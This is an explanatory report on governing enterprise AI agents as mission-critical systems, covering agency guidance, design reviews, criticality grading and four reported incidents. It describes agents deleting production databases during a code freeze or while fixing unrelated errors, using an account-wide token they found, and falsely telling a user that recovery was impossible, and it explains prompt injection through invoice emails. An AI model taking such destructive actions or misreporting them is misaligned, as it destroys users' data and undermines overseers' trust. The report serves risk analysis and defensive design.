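# Treating agentic AI as mission-critical systems: design reviews, safety engineering and policy controls in enterprises

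## What does it mean to treat an AI agent as mission-critical?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools (other software that can, for example, read a file, change a record or make a payment). A mission-critical system is one whose failure stops or seriously harms an organisation's essential work. The label began in aerospace and defence and has since spread to telecommunications, finance, healthcare and industrial automation, according to *Mission Critical*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE. Engineers in those fields follow stricter rules for these systems than for ordinary software. Companies now give agents credentials and authority over live records, which raises the question of how far those rules can govern software built around a language model.

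### The parts of an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model that, on its own, can only produce text in response to text. Surrounding software turns some of its output into tool calls and feeds the results back to it. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies list an agent's other parts in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026): tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, plus the privileges under which the agent acts. Data sources are the documents, databases and web pages whose contents reach the model. Memory carries notes from one step or task to the next. Credentials, the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity, determine the most damage an agent can do.

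These parts work in a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent observes the current state, reasons about the next action, acts, and updates its memory, repeating these steps until some condition ends the run. Errors can accumulate from one pass to the next, and an early action may be irreversible by the time anyone sees the final result.

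A hypothetical company has an accounts-payable agent that handles 500 invoices a day. The agent reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, checks the purchase-order database to confirm that the company ordered what it is being billed for, and schedules payments. It can also edit supplier records, including bank details. The finance department has given it the goal of paying valid invoices on time.

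A chatbot running on the same model could read one of those invoices and draft a reply, but a clerk would decide what to do with the draft. The agent acts without waiting for a clerk. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a shift from passive text interfaces to components whose outputs directly change the state of external systems. A clerk can correct a misread account number in a chatbot's draft, but the same mistake by the agent results in a lost payment.

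The company could also have bought fixed automation, as many companies have. *Governing Agentic AI in Enterprise Operations* (Koumpan and Dimpi, 2026) contrasts agents with robotic process automation and decision engines, which follow explicitly programmed instructions. A conventional invoice program might schedule payment if the invoice matches the purchase order, send it to a clerk if not, and never do anything else. Much of the agent's appeal is that it can cope with an invoice in a layout nobody foresaw, or work out that two part-deliveries belong to one order. But it is also less predictable. *Agent-Sentry* (Damianakis, 2026) points out that nobody knows beforehand the full set of functions an agentic system offers or the exact order in which it will execute them. A reviewer can list the conventional program's paths, but can list only the agent's tools and permissions, not every sequence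 in which the model might use them.

In practice the boundary is blurry. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent architectures, notes that developers increasingly confine models within graphs and state machines, which restrict the order of steps and leave room for checkpoints and human approvals. The invoice company could let the model read invoices and have ordinary code do the rest. How much the model gets to choose is a design decision, and probably the one with the largest effect on risk.

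### Mission-critical and safety-critical

NASA (2022), in its software engineering requirements, defines mission-critical software as software that can cause, contribute to or mitigate the loss of capabilities essential to the primary mission objectives. This definition includes safeguards, because they can mitigate such a loss. For example, a small program that blocks an agent's payments to unverified bank accounts is as critical as the agent.

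The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *mission critical* systems as national security systems and any others that process information whose loss, misuse, disclosure or unauthorised modification would have a debilitating impact on an agency's mission. This definition accounts for failures that engineers who think mainly about outages can miss, such as the invoice agent sending payments to a thief while running without downtime.

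A safety-critical system, in the narrow sense, is one whose failure can injure people. Some official definitions are broader. NIST defines safety to include freedom from damage to equipment, property and the environment, and NASA counts mission failure among the outcomes that make a system safety-critical. The narrow sense is more useful for a business because it separates the risk of injuring people from the risk of harming the business, and the two call for different evidence and often different regulators. The invoice agent could seriously harm the company without injuring anyone. An agent that adjusted drug doses in a hospital would be both mission-critical and safety-critical.

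Under a strict definition, the invoice agent may not be mission-critical. IEEE reserves the term for systems whose absence causes immediate and irreversible disruption of a primary function, and separates them from business-critical systems, which affect an organisation's operations. Most companies could pay their suppliers a day late if the agent were unavailable. But an agent that corrupted several thousand supplier records, or sent a month's payments to the wrong accounts, could stop deliveries and then production. Whether an agent is mission-critical therefore depends on what its failure would do in a particular organisation, given the permissions it has there. The same agent with read-only access would not qualify.

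Engineers turn this judgement into a criticality tier, which sets how strict the work must be. According to NIST, the level should rise with the seriousness of the expected direct and indirect effects of incorrect behaviour. NASA has six software classes and applies fewer and less rigorous requirements to the lower ones. Once engineers have assigned a class, they trace requirements to hazards (system states that can lead to a loss) and test those requirements. Peers review requirements, plans and test procedures against a checklist. Change control sets which versions are in use and who may authorise a new one. When something fails, engineers grade the defect by severity and track it until they have dealt with it. For serious defects, they also examine the process that let the defect through.

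NASA adds design rules that apply to both mission-critical and safety-critical software. The software must start in a known safe state and be able to return to one. It must reject out-of-sequence commands that would create a hazard if executed, and no single software event or action may set off an identified hazard. For the invoice agent, that last rule would mean that one email could never trigger both a change to a supplier's bank details and a payment to the new account. NASA places its own finance and procurement software in Class F, for general business computing, although it acknowledges that a defect there may affect mission objectives or even system safety. A scheme that classifies software by type can place an accounts-payable agent too low.

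### Where agents strain the practice

An AI agent may fail a test it has already passed, whereas traditional software engineering relies on repeatable results. NASA, for example, requires them from unit tests, which check individual pieces of code. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that identical prompts may produce different actions, because the model's output has a random element and the surrounding text and environment vary. A correct result on one invoice is therefore only one sample from a distribution, and it is more useful to measure how often the agent errs. Error rates that sound small should be converted into numbers of events. At 500 invoices a day, one wrong payment per thousand would mean about one every two working days.

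NASA expects requirements to be unambiguous, complete, consistent and individually verifiable. People deploy agents largely so that they can state a goal without writing such requirements, and the six agencies treat the ability to accomplish underspecified objectives as one of the things that sets agents apart from earlier LLM systems. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. The goal "Pay valid invoices on time" is also underspecified, because it doesn't say whether an invoice with a missing purchase order is valid, and the requirement to pay on time favours treating it as valid.

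Input is a harder problem. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that an agent must take in content from people the company has no reason to trust and then act on it. This allows prompt injection, in which the model treats input text as instructions even though its author has no authority to give them. NASA requires integrity checks on inputs, which catch a malformed file or an impossible date. They do little against a well-formed invoice that asks the recipient to update the sender's bank details before paying, and some such requests are genuine. A conventional program would store that line as text or ignore it, whereas a language model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's message in the same form.

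The model also usually belongs to another company. NASA requires engineers to test a bought component to the same level as one they built themselves. A company that rents its model as an online service cannot inspect how the supplier trained it, and the supplier may update or withdraw a version on its own schedule. Earlier test results then no longer describe the model in use. Koumpan and Dimpi note that the customer's business data also drift away from the model's training data, and that the interfaces of connected tools change. They call for the usual remedies of version control, testing gates, deployment approvals and rollback (a return to an earlier known-good state). These work only as far as the customer controls the version, which depends on the contract as well as on engineering.

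### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance mainly covers agents built on LLMs, including threats to them, weaknesses within them and risks from their own behaviour. It sorts those risks into five groups (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability) and recommends how to design, develop, deploy and operate agents. The advice is general and creates no legal duties, and the agencies disclaim liability for losses by anyone who relies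 on it.

ASD's ACSC and its partners observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities", but advise that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". These statements are compatible because the first reports what organisations do and the second recommends what they should do. A low-risk task can also be part of a mission-critical system. For example, an agent might only sort a company's invoices by supplier, with permission only to read the mailbox, within an important business process. The agencies present their caution as provisional, advising organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

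Some tension remains, because the agencies also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, which a reader who took their advice literally would never need. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an agent that handles procurement approvals has broad access to financial systems. They present the problem as excessive access rather than the use of an agent for procurement. The most likely explanation is that the agencies expect many organisations to go further than they advise and want them to do so carefully. Taken literally, though, their recommended use excludes an agent that edits bank details and schedules payments, so a company that deploys one needs a good argument of its own.

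### Existing practice or new methods

The same agencies write that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, so organisations should handle them within established cyber security frameworks and apply known principles such as defence in depth (several overlapping protections), access management, monitoring and incident response. The case for this is strong because an agent's payment request goes over a network to a server that can refuse it, regardless of how the model produced it. A separate AI programme could also leave the agent's credentials to people who do not normally manage credentials.

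The opposing view is common among executives who sell or run these systems. In TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice*, Michael Privat of the healthcare services company Availity argues that agents fail through chains of decisions that each looked reasonable at the time, so checking each output separately misses the problem. The article also cites a survey of 206 organisations by the software company R Systems and the research firm Everest Group, in which only 7% had policies specific to agents. That figure is weak evidence here because it doesn't show whether the 7% had fewer failures than the rest, and because R Systems develops AI systems commercially.

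Koumpan and Dimpi, who work for IBM and so also have a commercial interest, take a middle position, arguing that separation of duties, least privilege, audit trails and change control "remain necessary but are no longer sufficient". Much of what they add is a tighter version of existing controls. For example, giving an agent its own identity and access that expires when the task ends is access management with shorter intervals. The six agencies concede more than their headline position suggests. They accept that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always translate to agents. They also accept that analysing components one at a time is insufficient, and so recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. This recommendation also draws mostly on an older discipline, since STPA comes from safety engineering.

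A US document of 16 October 2026 combines the two views. In it, NIST, the NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these draw on NIST's existing incident-response framework. The document also adds a new category, the "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order tells US agencies to use for AI). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident, because an agent has taken significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. Actions that result from prompt injection do not count, since an adversary instructed them. If a forged email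 induced the invoice agent to redirect a payment, the company's security team would recognise an attack. If the agent altered a supplier record on its own initiative to get a blocked invoice through, a team trained to find attackers might spend a long time searching for one who did not exist.

The strongest argument for new methods is that they are needed to prove an agent safe, more than to protect against its failures. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal approaches, finds weaknesses at every stage of showing that an agent's plans are safe. Translating a rule from ordinary language into logic may distort its meaning, the formal model used for checking may misdescribe the real system, and enforcement may block a single unsafe action without settling whether the whole task is safe. For example, a payment limit that stops one transfer of €100,000 will allow twenty of €5,000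 unless somebody thought to limit the total. Existing practice can supply that limit, but it offers much less help in establishing that the list of limits is complete when nobody can list what the agent might do. Al-Refai and colleagues want an assurance framework for agents comparable to the graded certification already used in aviation and automotive engineering. They report that all four of the engineering fields they surveyed lack standard evaluations, link formal verification only weakly to runtime monitoring, and have inadequate human oversight.

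## How have agents failed in organisations?

The best-documented failures of AI agents inside companies come from software development, where engineers have let coding agents work on or near running systems. In two cases, an agent deleted a live database. In a third, journalists reported that an agent took down part of a cloud service, but the company blamed its own access settings. In the fourth, an engineer at an online shop followed bad advice from an AI tool during a week of outages. By all accounts, the damage came from ordinary work that went wrong, not from anyone attacking the systems or tricking the agents.

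### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app there when the agent deleted the production database, which held live data. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent could reach the live data because development and production shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had warned the agent about it eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as written instructions to the model, and according to SaaStr, Replit's architecture had no way to enforce one. The agent ran its destructive commands after some database queries came back empty.

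The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reported. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done, but also offers a simpler explanation for the false claim about recovery, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. He told Fortune that he now knows to challenge such statements.

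Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Replit now documents separate databases for the published app and the editor. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that a planning mode amounts to an enforceable freeze. That doubt seems right, because a user who leaves planning mode to fix one thing again depends on the agent to leave everything else alone.

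### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 25 April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, described on social media how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, identified the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, and that volume held the production database.

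Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. The agent found a Railway access token in a file on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion request. Railway's tokens can cover a single project, a workspace or a whole account, and this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

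Railway already had a safeguard against this mistake, but it covered only people using the dashboard, who had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. When a program sent the same request through Railway's application programming interface (API), which lets software give instructions to other software, Railway deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. The request also made the volume's backups look unavailable, so PocketOS appeared to have lost those too.

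Crane reported 30 hours of disruption, during which his customers were without three months of reservations and all recent sign-ups. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane. Most of the disruption therefore seems to have come before the right person at Railway knew about it.

Railway then changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents this as protection against runaway scripts and overeager agents. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would reconsider how it presents the choice of token. Crane wanted a further safeguard, a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. The delay would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed the loss quickly, but a company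 that opens an archive once a quarter might not notice its deletion within 48 hours.

At least one customer has described a similar incident that attracted no press coverage. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the user johanstivenrengifo wrote that they had asked the integrated agent to analyse a connection error. The agent reportedly deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of backups, and set up an empty replacement. Nobody has verified this publicly. It also fits poorly with Abdelwahab's description of Railway's own agent, which is supposed to hold destructive operations for the user to review. The user did not say whether they had approved the deletion.

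### Amazon's cloud service, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business, and Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses and sells. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight and that two outages followed. In the newspaper's account of the December outage, summarised in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the agent decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week.

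Amazon disputes almost all of this. It says the interruption affected one service, which customers use to examine their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It calls the report of a second outage entirely false. Even so, it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

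The two explanations are compatible. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment, so the newspaper's sources could be right about that and Amazon right about the role. Amazon's comparison with other tools is weaker. A conventional script with the same permissions would delete an environment only if somebody had written that step into it, whereas an agent can delete one without anyone having considered that step. A human engineer could also decide to delete it, but would probably know which systems customers were using.

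### Amazon's online shop, March 2026

In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). More than 22,000 users reported problems to an outage tracker, according to Fortune (2026). The figures for commercial damage are less reliable because they come from Kotak Neo, a stockbroker's site that repeats a press report about internal records. It gives about 120,000 lost orders for an incident on 2 March and 6.3 million for another on 5 March.

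AI's role in the outages is disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document that Amazon staff had prepared for a meeting about them. The earlier version named changes made with generative AI as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone removed this before the meeting. Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have. Amazon did not say which incident it was, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the lost orders, if any, resulted from the tool's advice.

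This may not be an agent failure. Roytburg quotes Amazon's sentence about the wiki with the words "an agent", but the statement on Amazon's website uses "an AI tool". In both versions, a person took the action. The case still matters for agents because it shows that an error can get through even when a person stands between the model's output and the running system, which is a common safeguard.

Accounts of what Amazon changed also conflict. According to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*, which cites the Financial Times, experienced staff would have to review AI-assisted changes before approval. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, a spokesperson denies that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted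 change. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day reset on 335 of the most critical retail systems, during which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

These accounts are consistent if the stricter rules apply to all changes to critical systems, whether or not AI wrote them. Amazon could then truthfully deny having a rule about AI, even though engineers who use AI faced more review than before. An internal note by Dave Treadwell, who runs the retail infrastructure, supports this reading. According to Roytburg, citing CNBC, Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" in deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. A rule based on the system's importance is also easier to apply than one based on authorship, which would require engineers to declare how much of each change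 came from a model.

### Sorting the cases

The five risk categories in the joint guidance of May 2026 can help sort these cases. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. In the guidance's procurement scenario, the company checks the agent's permissions only once, at first deployment. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can later approve payments in the agent's name, and the logs look normal. Design and configuration risks come from how a company assembles and configures the system, for instance when software checks permissions at start-up and relies on that result for every later action.

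Behaviour risks cover unexpected or harmful actions by the agent, whether it misread its goal or someone manipulated it. ASD's ACSC and its partners imagine an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks make it hard to establish what happened, why, and who is responsible. The agencies also put inaccurate output in this category, because models often give no sign that an answer is a guess.

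| Case | Privilege | Design and configuration | Behaviour | Structure | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Write access to live data during development | One database for development and live use | Destructive commands during a freeze | No clear role | False statement that recovery was impossible |
| PocketOS | Token for the whole account | Immediate deletion through the API | Deletion as a fix for an unrelated problem | One request reached the database and its backups at another company | Founder and host blame different parts of the system |
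| Amazon cloud | Role broader than intended | Misconfigured access controls | Reported choice to delete and re-create an environment | No clear role | Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree on the cause |
| Amazon shop | No clear role | One user's error could spread widely | No clear role | Outdated wiki fed the tool's advice | Inaccurate advice, and a dispute over the part AI played |

Each case falls into at least three categories, and some facts could fit two. Amazon's misconfigured role, for example, is a configuration error that produced excess privilege, and the guidance lists misconfiguration among the causes of privilege problems. If PocketOS had to be assigned to a single category, almost any of them could be defended. The categories therefore work better as a checklist for reviewers than as a way to count incidents.

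In the two database deletions, the agent's behaviour started the incident, but its access determined the extent of the damage. If the PocketOS agent had held a token for the staging project alone, the same wrong guess would have destroyed only test data. The companies' announced remedies mostly concern access, databases, delays and review. Replit also gave its agent better documentation, which might improve its behaviour, but neither Replit nor Railway relied on the agent to make better decisions next time. These priorities are sensible because an engineer can check whether a token is limited to one project in a way that they can't check whether a model will guess.

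Three of the agencies' five scenarios depend on a malicious person, but none of the four real cases involves one. Companies that prepare mainly for attackers will miss failures that happen without them. The hypothetical accounts-payable agent could damage supplier records without receiving a forged invoice, for example by mistaking one of two suppliers with similar names for a duplicate and deleting its record to clear an error.

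The cases also include no good example of the structural failure the agencies describe, in which agents hand tasks to one another and accept each other's mistakes as fact. Perhaps few companies yet run agents this way on important systems. Such failures may also be harder to recognise than a missing database.

### What case reports cannot show

These case reports don't establish a failure rate, because nobody publishes a count of the agents that run without incident. Suppose ten companies a year lose a database to an agent. The yearly risk per company is one in 1,000 if 10,000 companies give agents that kind of access, but one in 100,000 if a million do, which might compare well with the risk from human engineers.

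Comparing agents with conventional software would require the same missing figures. According to Engadget, a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, among others, and Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software. That outage did far more damage than the one involving Kiro. In 2012, ordinary software nearly ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in less than an hour. The agent cases do show that certain failures are possible, and these include deletion during an unrelated task and disregard of a repeated instruction. That may be enough evidence for a company deciding whether to give an agent access to a live database.

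The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Crane's post about PocketOS drew more than 6.8 million views, and Lemkin documented his experiment publicly as it happened. The Amazon stories depended on leaks to journalists. A company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Dramatic failures are also easier to report, because staff will notice a deleted database within minutes but may not notice until an audit that an agent has been assigning one invoice in 200 to the wrong cost centre. Coding agents may be prominent in the record because of the access developers have given them, or merely because developers tend to write about their work online.

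These problems carry over into incident databases. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a press report that dates the PocketOS deletion to Friday 25 April, although that date was a Saturday. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public monitor, lists significant data loss, but both Crane and Railway say that Railway recovered the data. Researchers who count or grade incidents from such entries will repeat the errors. Commentary can also rely on disputed accounts of a cause. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* draws lessons about enterprise risk from the Amazon shop outages and reports Amazon's denial, but the lessons depend a good deal on whose account is right.

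An agent's explanation of its own failure is poor evidence. After the deletion, Crane asked the PocketOS agent what had happened, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is plausible and fits the known facts, but a language model produces such a reply in the same way as any other text, by continuing the conversation, and a user who demands a confession is likely to get one. The Replit agent reportedly admitted to panicking, and in the same episode gave Lemkin false information about his backups. Records of the requests an agent sent are much stronger evidence. Railway had such a record and published the deletion command.

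The parties disagree most about whether the agent or the access settings were at fault. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway's API. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that permitted everything, which puts most of the responsibility on the customer, though he also had the API changed. Amazon, which sells the agent, blames the settings. None of them is neutral. In the PocketOS case, either a narrower token or a more cautious agent would have prevented the loss, so it is a mistake to treat the two explanations as alternatives. For such cases the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, an investigation method that looks for causes across the whole system. Outsiders can't carry out such an analysis because the public accounts omit the agent's full instructions, the complete log and the history of who granted which permission.

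It is just as hard to tell whether the remedies work. There is good reason to expect separate databases at Replit to prevent one kind of failure. But nobody knows how many deletions happened before these changes, so a year without another widely reported one would be little evidence that any of them worked.

Incidents during developers' own tests need separate treatment. NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote their October 2026 practices for that setting. Testers may deliberately remove safeguards, or set tasks that no business would assign, to find out what a model can do. An agent's escape from a test is therefore weak evidence of how often an invoice agent will misbehave. The organisational lapses in these incidents are more relevant to businesses that use agents. A company can also believe that it has isolated an agent when the configuration leaves a route open, as Lemkin's team believed about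 its database, and it can be slow to tell the people affected.

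## What should a design review of an agent decide?

A design review formally examines what a system may do, how it can fail and what evidence supports it, before the system is built or released. Reviewers of an AI agent first have to decide whether the task needs an agent, which actions and data to allow it, how serious its failures could be, and which decisions stay with people. They then decide on the architecture, the evidence they want to see, and the conditions for release and for a repeat review. The order matters because each answer limits the options for the next. A company that chooses the architecture first may build an agent for a task that a short program could do.

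The evidence for reviewing designs early comes mostly from older control systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) cites a study by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, and design and implementation in another 15%. Testing a system against its specification does little good when the specification is wrong, so the findings support reviewing it early. But the sample is small, and the study doesn't show that a review would have caught the errors.

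### Does the task need an agent?

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that teams write an Agency Justification Record, a short document explaining why nothing simpler would do. A task is a good candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can reliably predict the steps or their order.
- The work depends on ambiguous or unstructured material.
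- The work requires actions across several systems.
- Someone can check progress before harm occurs.
- The team can limit the damage, for example with reversible actions or approvals.
- The team can state in advance how much better than a simpler method the agent must be, and how it will measure this.

In one example from Arora and colleagues, a team proposes an agent that comments on programmers' code changes. The proposal fails four criteria because the steps are predictable, the input is structured, the agent would only read from one system, and the expected gain is small. Arora and colleagues would instead use a language model in a fixed sequence of steps. They want the team to keep a record of the rejected proposal so that nobody later adds an agent without knowing why the team decided against one.

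They also list conditions that rule out an agent however many criteria the task meets: a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents merely because the design looks neat. Taken literally, the third condition would exclude the accounts-payable agent, since a company can seldom recall a payment. It would also exclude their own main example, a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge, which they accept because a clinician must sign off the result. The sensible reading is that an agent may do the rest of the task but not the high-stakes step.

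At the invoice company, reviewers might well conclude that ordinary code should pay the invoices that match a purchase order and that an agent should handle only the rest. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly warns that deterministic workflows, which always follow the same rules, serve some uses better than agents do. If the company still wants an agent, it could commit to a threshold for success, because without one almost any result will look like a success to the people who built the agent. The threshold could be to halve, within 90 days, the number of invoices that clerks handle, without any rise in wrong payments.

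### Which actions and data may it have?

Reviewers next need an inventory of the agent's tools and data. *CAGE-1* (Roopam W. Sure, 2026), an evaluation framework for enterprise agents, recommends registering every tool with the types of action it permits, limits on its parameters, approval requirements and expectations for rollback. An entry such as "schedule a payment of up to €5,000 to an account already on file" is specific enough for reviewers to accept, change or refuse, whereas "access to the finance system" is too vague to review. The framework recommends similar records for data, covering which sources the agent may rely on, how fresh they must be, and what the agent may remember, for whom and for how long.

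A list of tools can understate what an agent can do. IMDA points out that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. That one tool allows hundreds of actions, so reviewers have to list the accounts the agent can log in to. They also have to look for credentials nobody meant to give it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in a file, which an inventory of the access granted for its task would have missed.

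The inventory should also show where outsiders' text can travel. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data moves through a system. At the invoice company, the map would follow the contents of a supplier's email into the model, then into the supplier database, and finally into a payment. Each step may look acceptable in isolation, but together they let a stranger choose, by email, where the company sends money.

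### Two established ways to grade criticality

The criticality tier determines how strict the remaining work must be. Aviation and industrial safety have long graded software, but in different ways.

Aviation authorities judge aircraft software largely against a standard, DO-178C. Software is graded by the worst effect its anomalous behaviour could have on an aircraft, according to Holloway and Graydon's *Explicate ’78* (2018), a NASA report for the US aviation regulator. Level A covers failures that could be catastrophic, usually through loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and Level E covers software with no effect on safety. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls as an example of Level A, braking systems of Level B and flight management systems of Level C. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, and someone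 other than the author must check 30 of them. Level D has 26 objectives, two of them with independent checks, and Level E has no objectives.

This grade does not depend on the likelihood of failure, so a company could grade an agent the same way before it had any error rates. The objectives are harder to borrow, because DO-178C requires developers to link every line of code to a requirement and to test every requirement, and no line in a language model corresponds to "do not pay the same invoice twice". Such objectives suit the ordinary software around the model much better. Holloway and Graydon also found that the argument for safety in DO-178C relies on a separate safety process, outside the document. An agent's tier depends on such a process too. If nobody has considered what a false bank account number could do, the tier will be too low, and all the work based on it will be held to too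 low a standard.

IEC 61508, an international standard, covers electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns and railway signalling. It grades safety functions, the specific things a system does to prevent an accident. One of the IEC's examples is opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. A function's safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how dependable it must be, measured by how many times rarer it must make the accident.

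| Level | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | More than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | More than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

Suppose an accident would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. The IEC calculates that a SIL 1 function with a risk reduction factor of 80 would reduce this to about once every 800 years, though the accident would be just as deadly.

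Engineers find the factor they need by dividing the frequency without the safeguard by the frequency they can tolerate. The same calculation works for financial losses. If the invoice agent got one payment in a thousand wrong, it would make 125 wrong payments in a year of 250 working days. A company that tolerates one a year would need a safeguard with a factor of 125, meaning it misses no more than one wrong payment in 125, which falls in the range for SIL 2.

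This is only an illustration, because the error rate is an assumption and a thief who sends forged invoices doesn't follow an average. A check on every payment is also needed far more often than an emergency valve, which changes how engineers measure its reliability. Under HSE's distinction, they state the probability of failure on each demand for functions needed no more than once a year, and failures per hour for those needed more often. Some risks are also too great for one safeguard. Engineers can use a risk graph, a chart that leads from judgements such as how often an event would occur to the required safety integrity level. In the version that Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* describes, one possible result is that a single electronic safety system is not enough.

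The most useful idea here for agents is that a safety integrity level (SIL) is "a property of a safety function". So a company can require far more reliability from a payment limit in ordinary code than it could ever demonstrate for the model, and focus its effort on the limit.

### Grading what an agent can do

IMDA offers risk factors written for agents. The factors that affect impact are how much error the field tolerates, the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, the scope of its actions, and whether anyone can reverse them. The factors that affect likelihood include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to external systems, and whether another company supplies or runs the agent. External systems appear in both lists because an agent can leak data to them and receive malicious text from them. Autonomy affects only likelihood. An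 agent with more freedom is harder to predict, but a payment to the wrong account costs the same whether the agent chose its own steps or followed a script.

IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors. A cautious company would set the tier by impact and let a high likelihood raise it. It would let a low likelihood lower the tier only after there was evidence from use, because likelihood estimates made before release usually come from the team that wants to release the agent.

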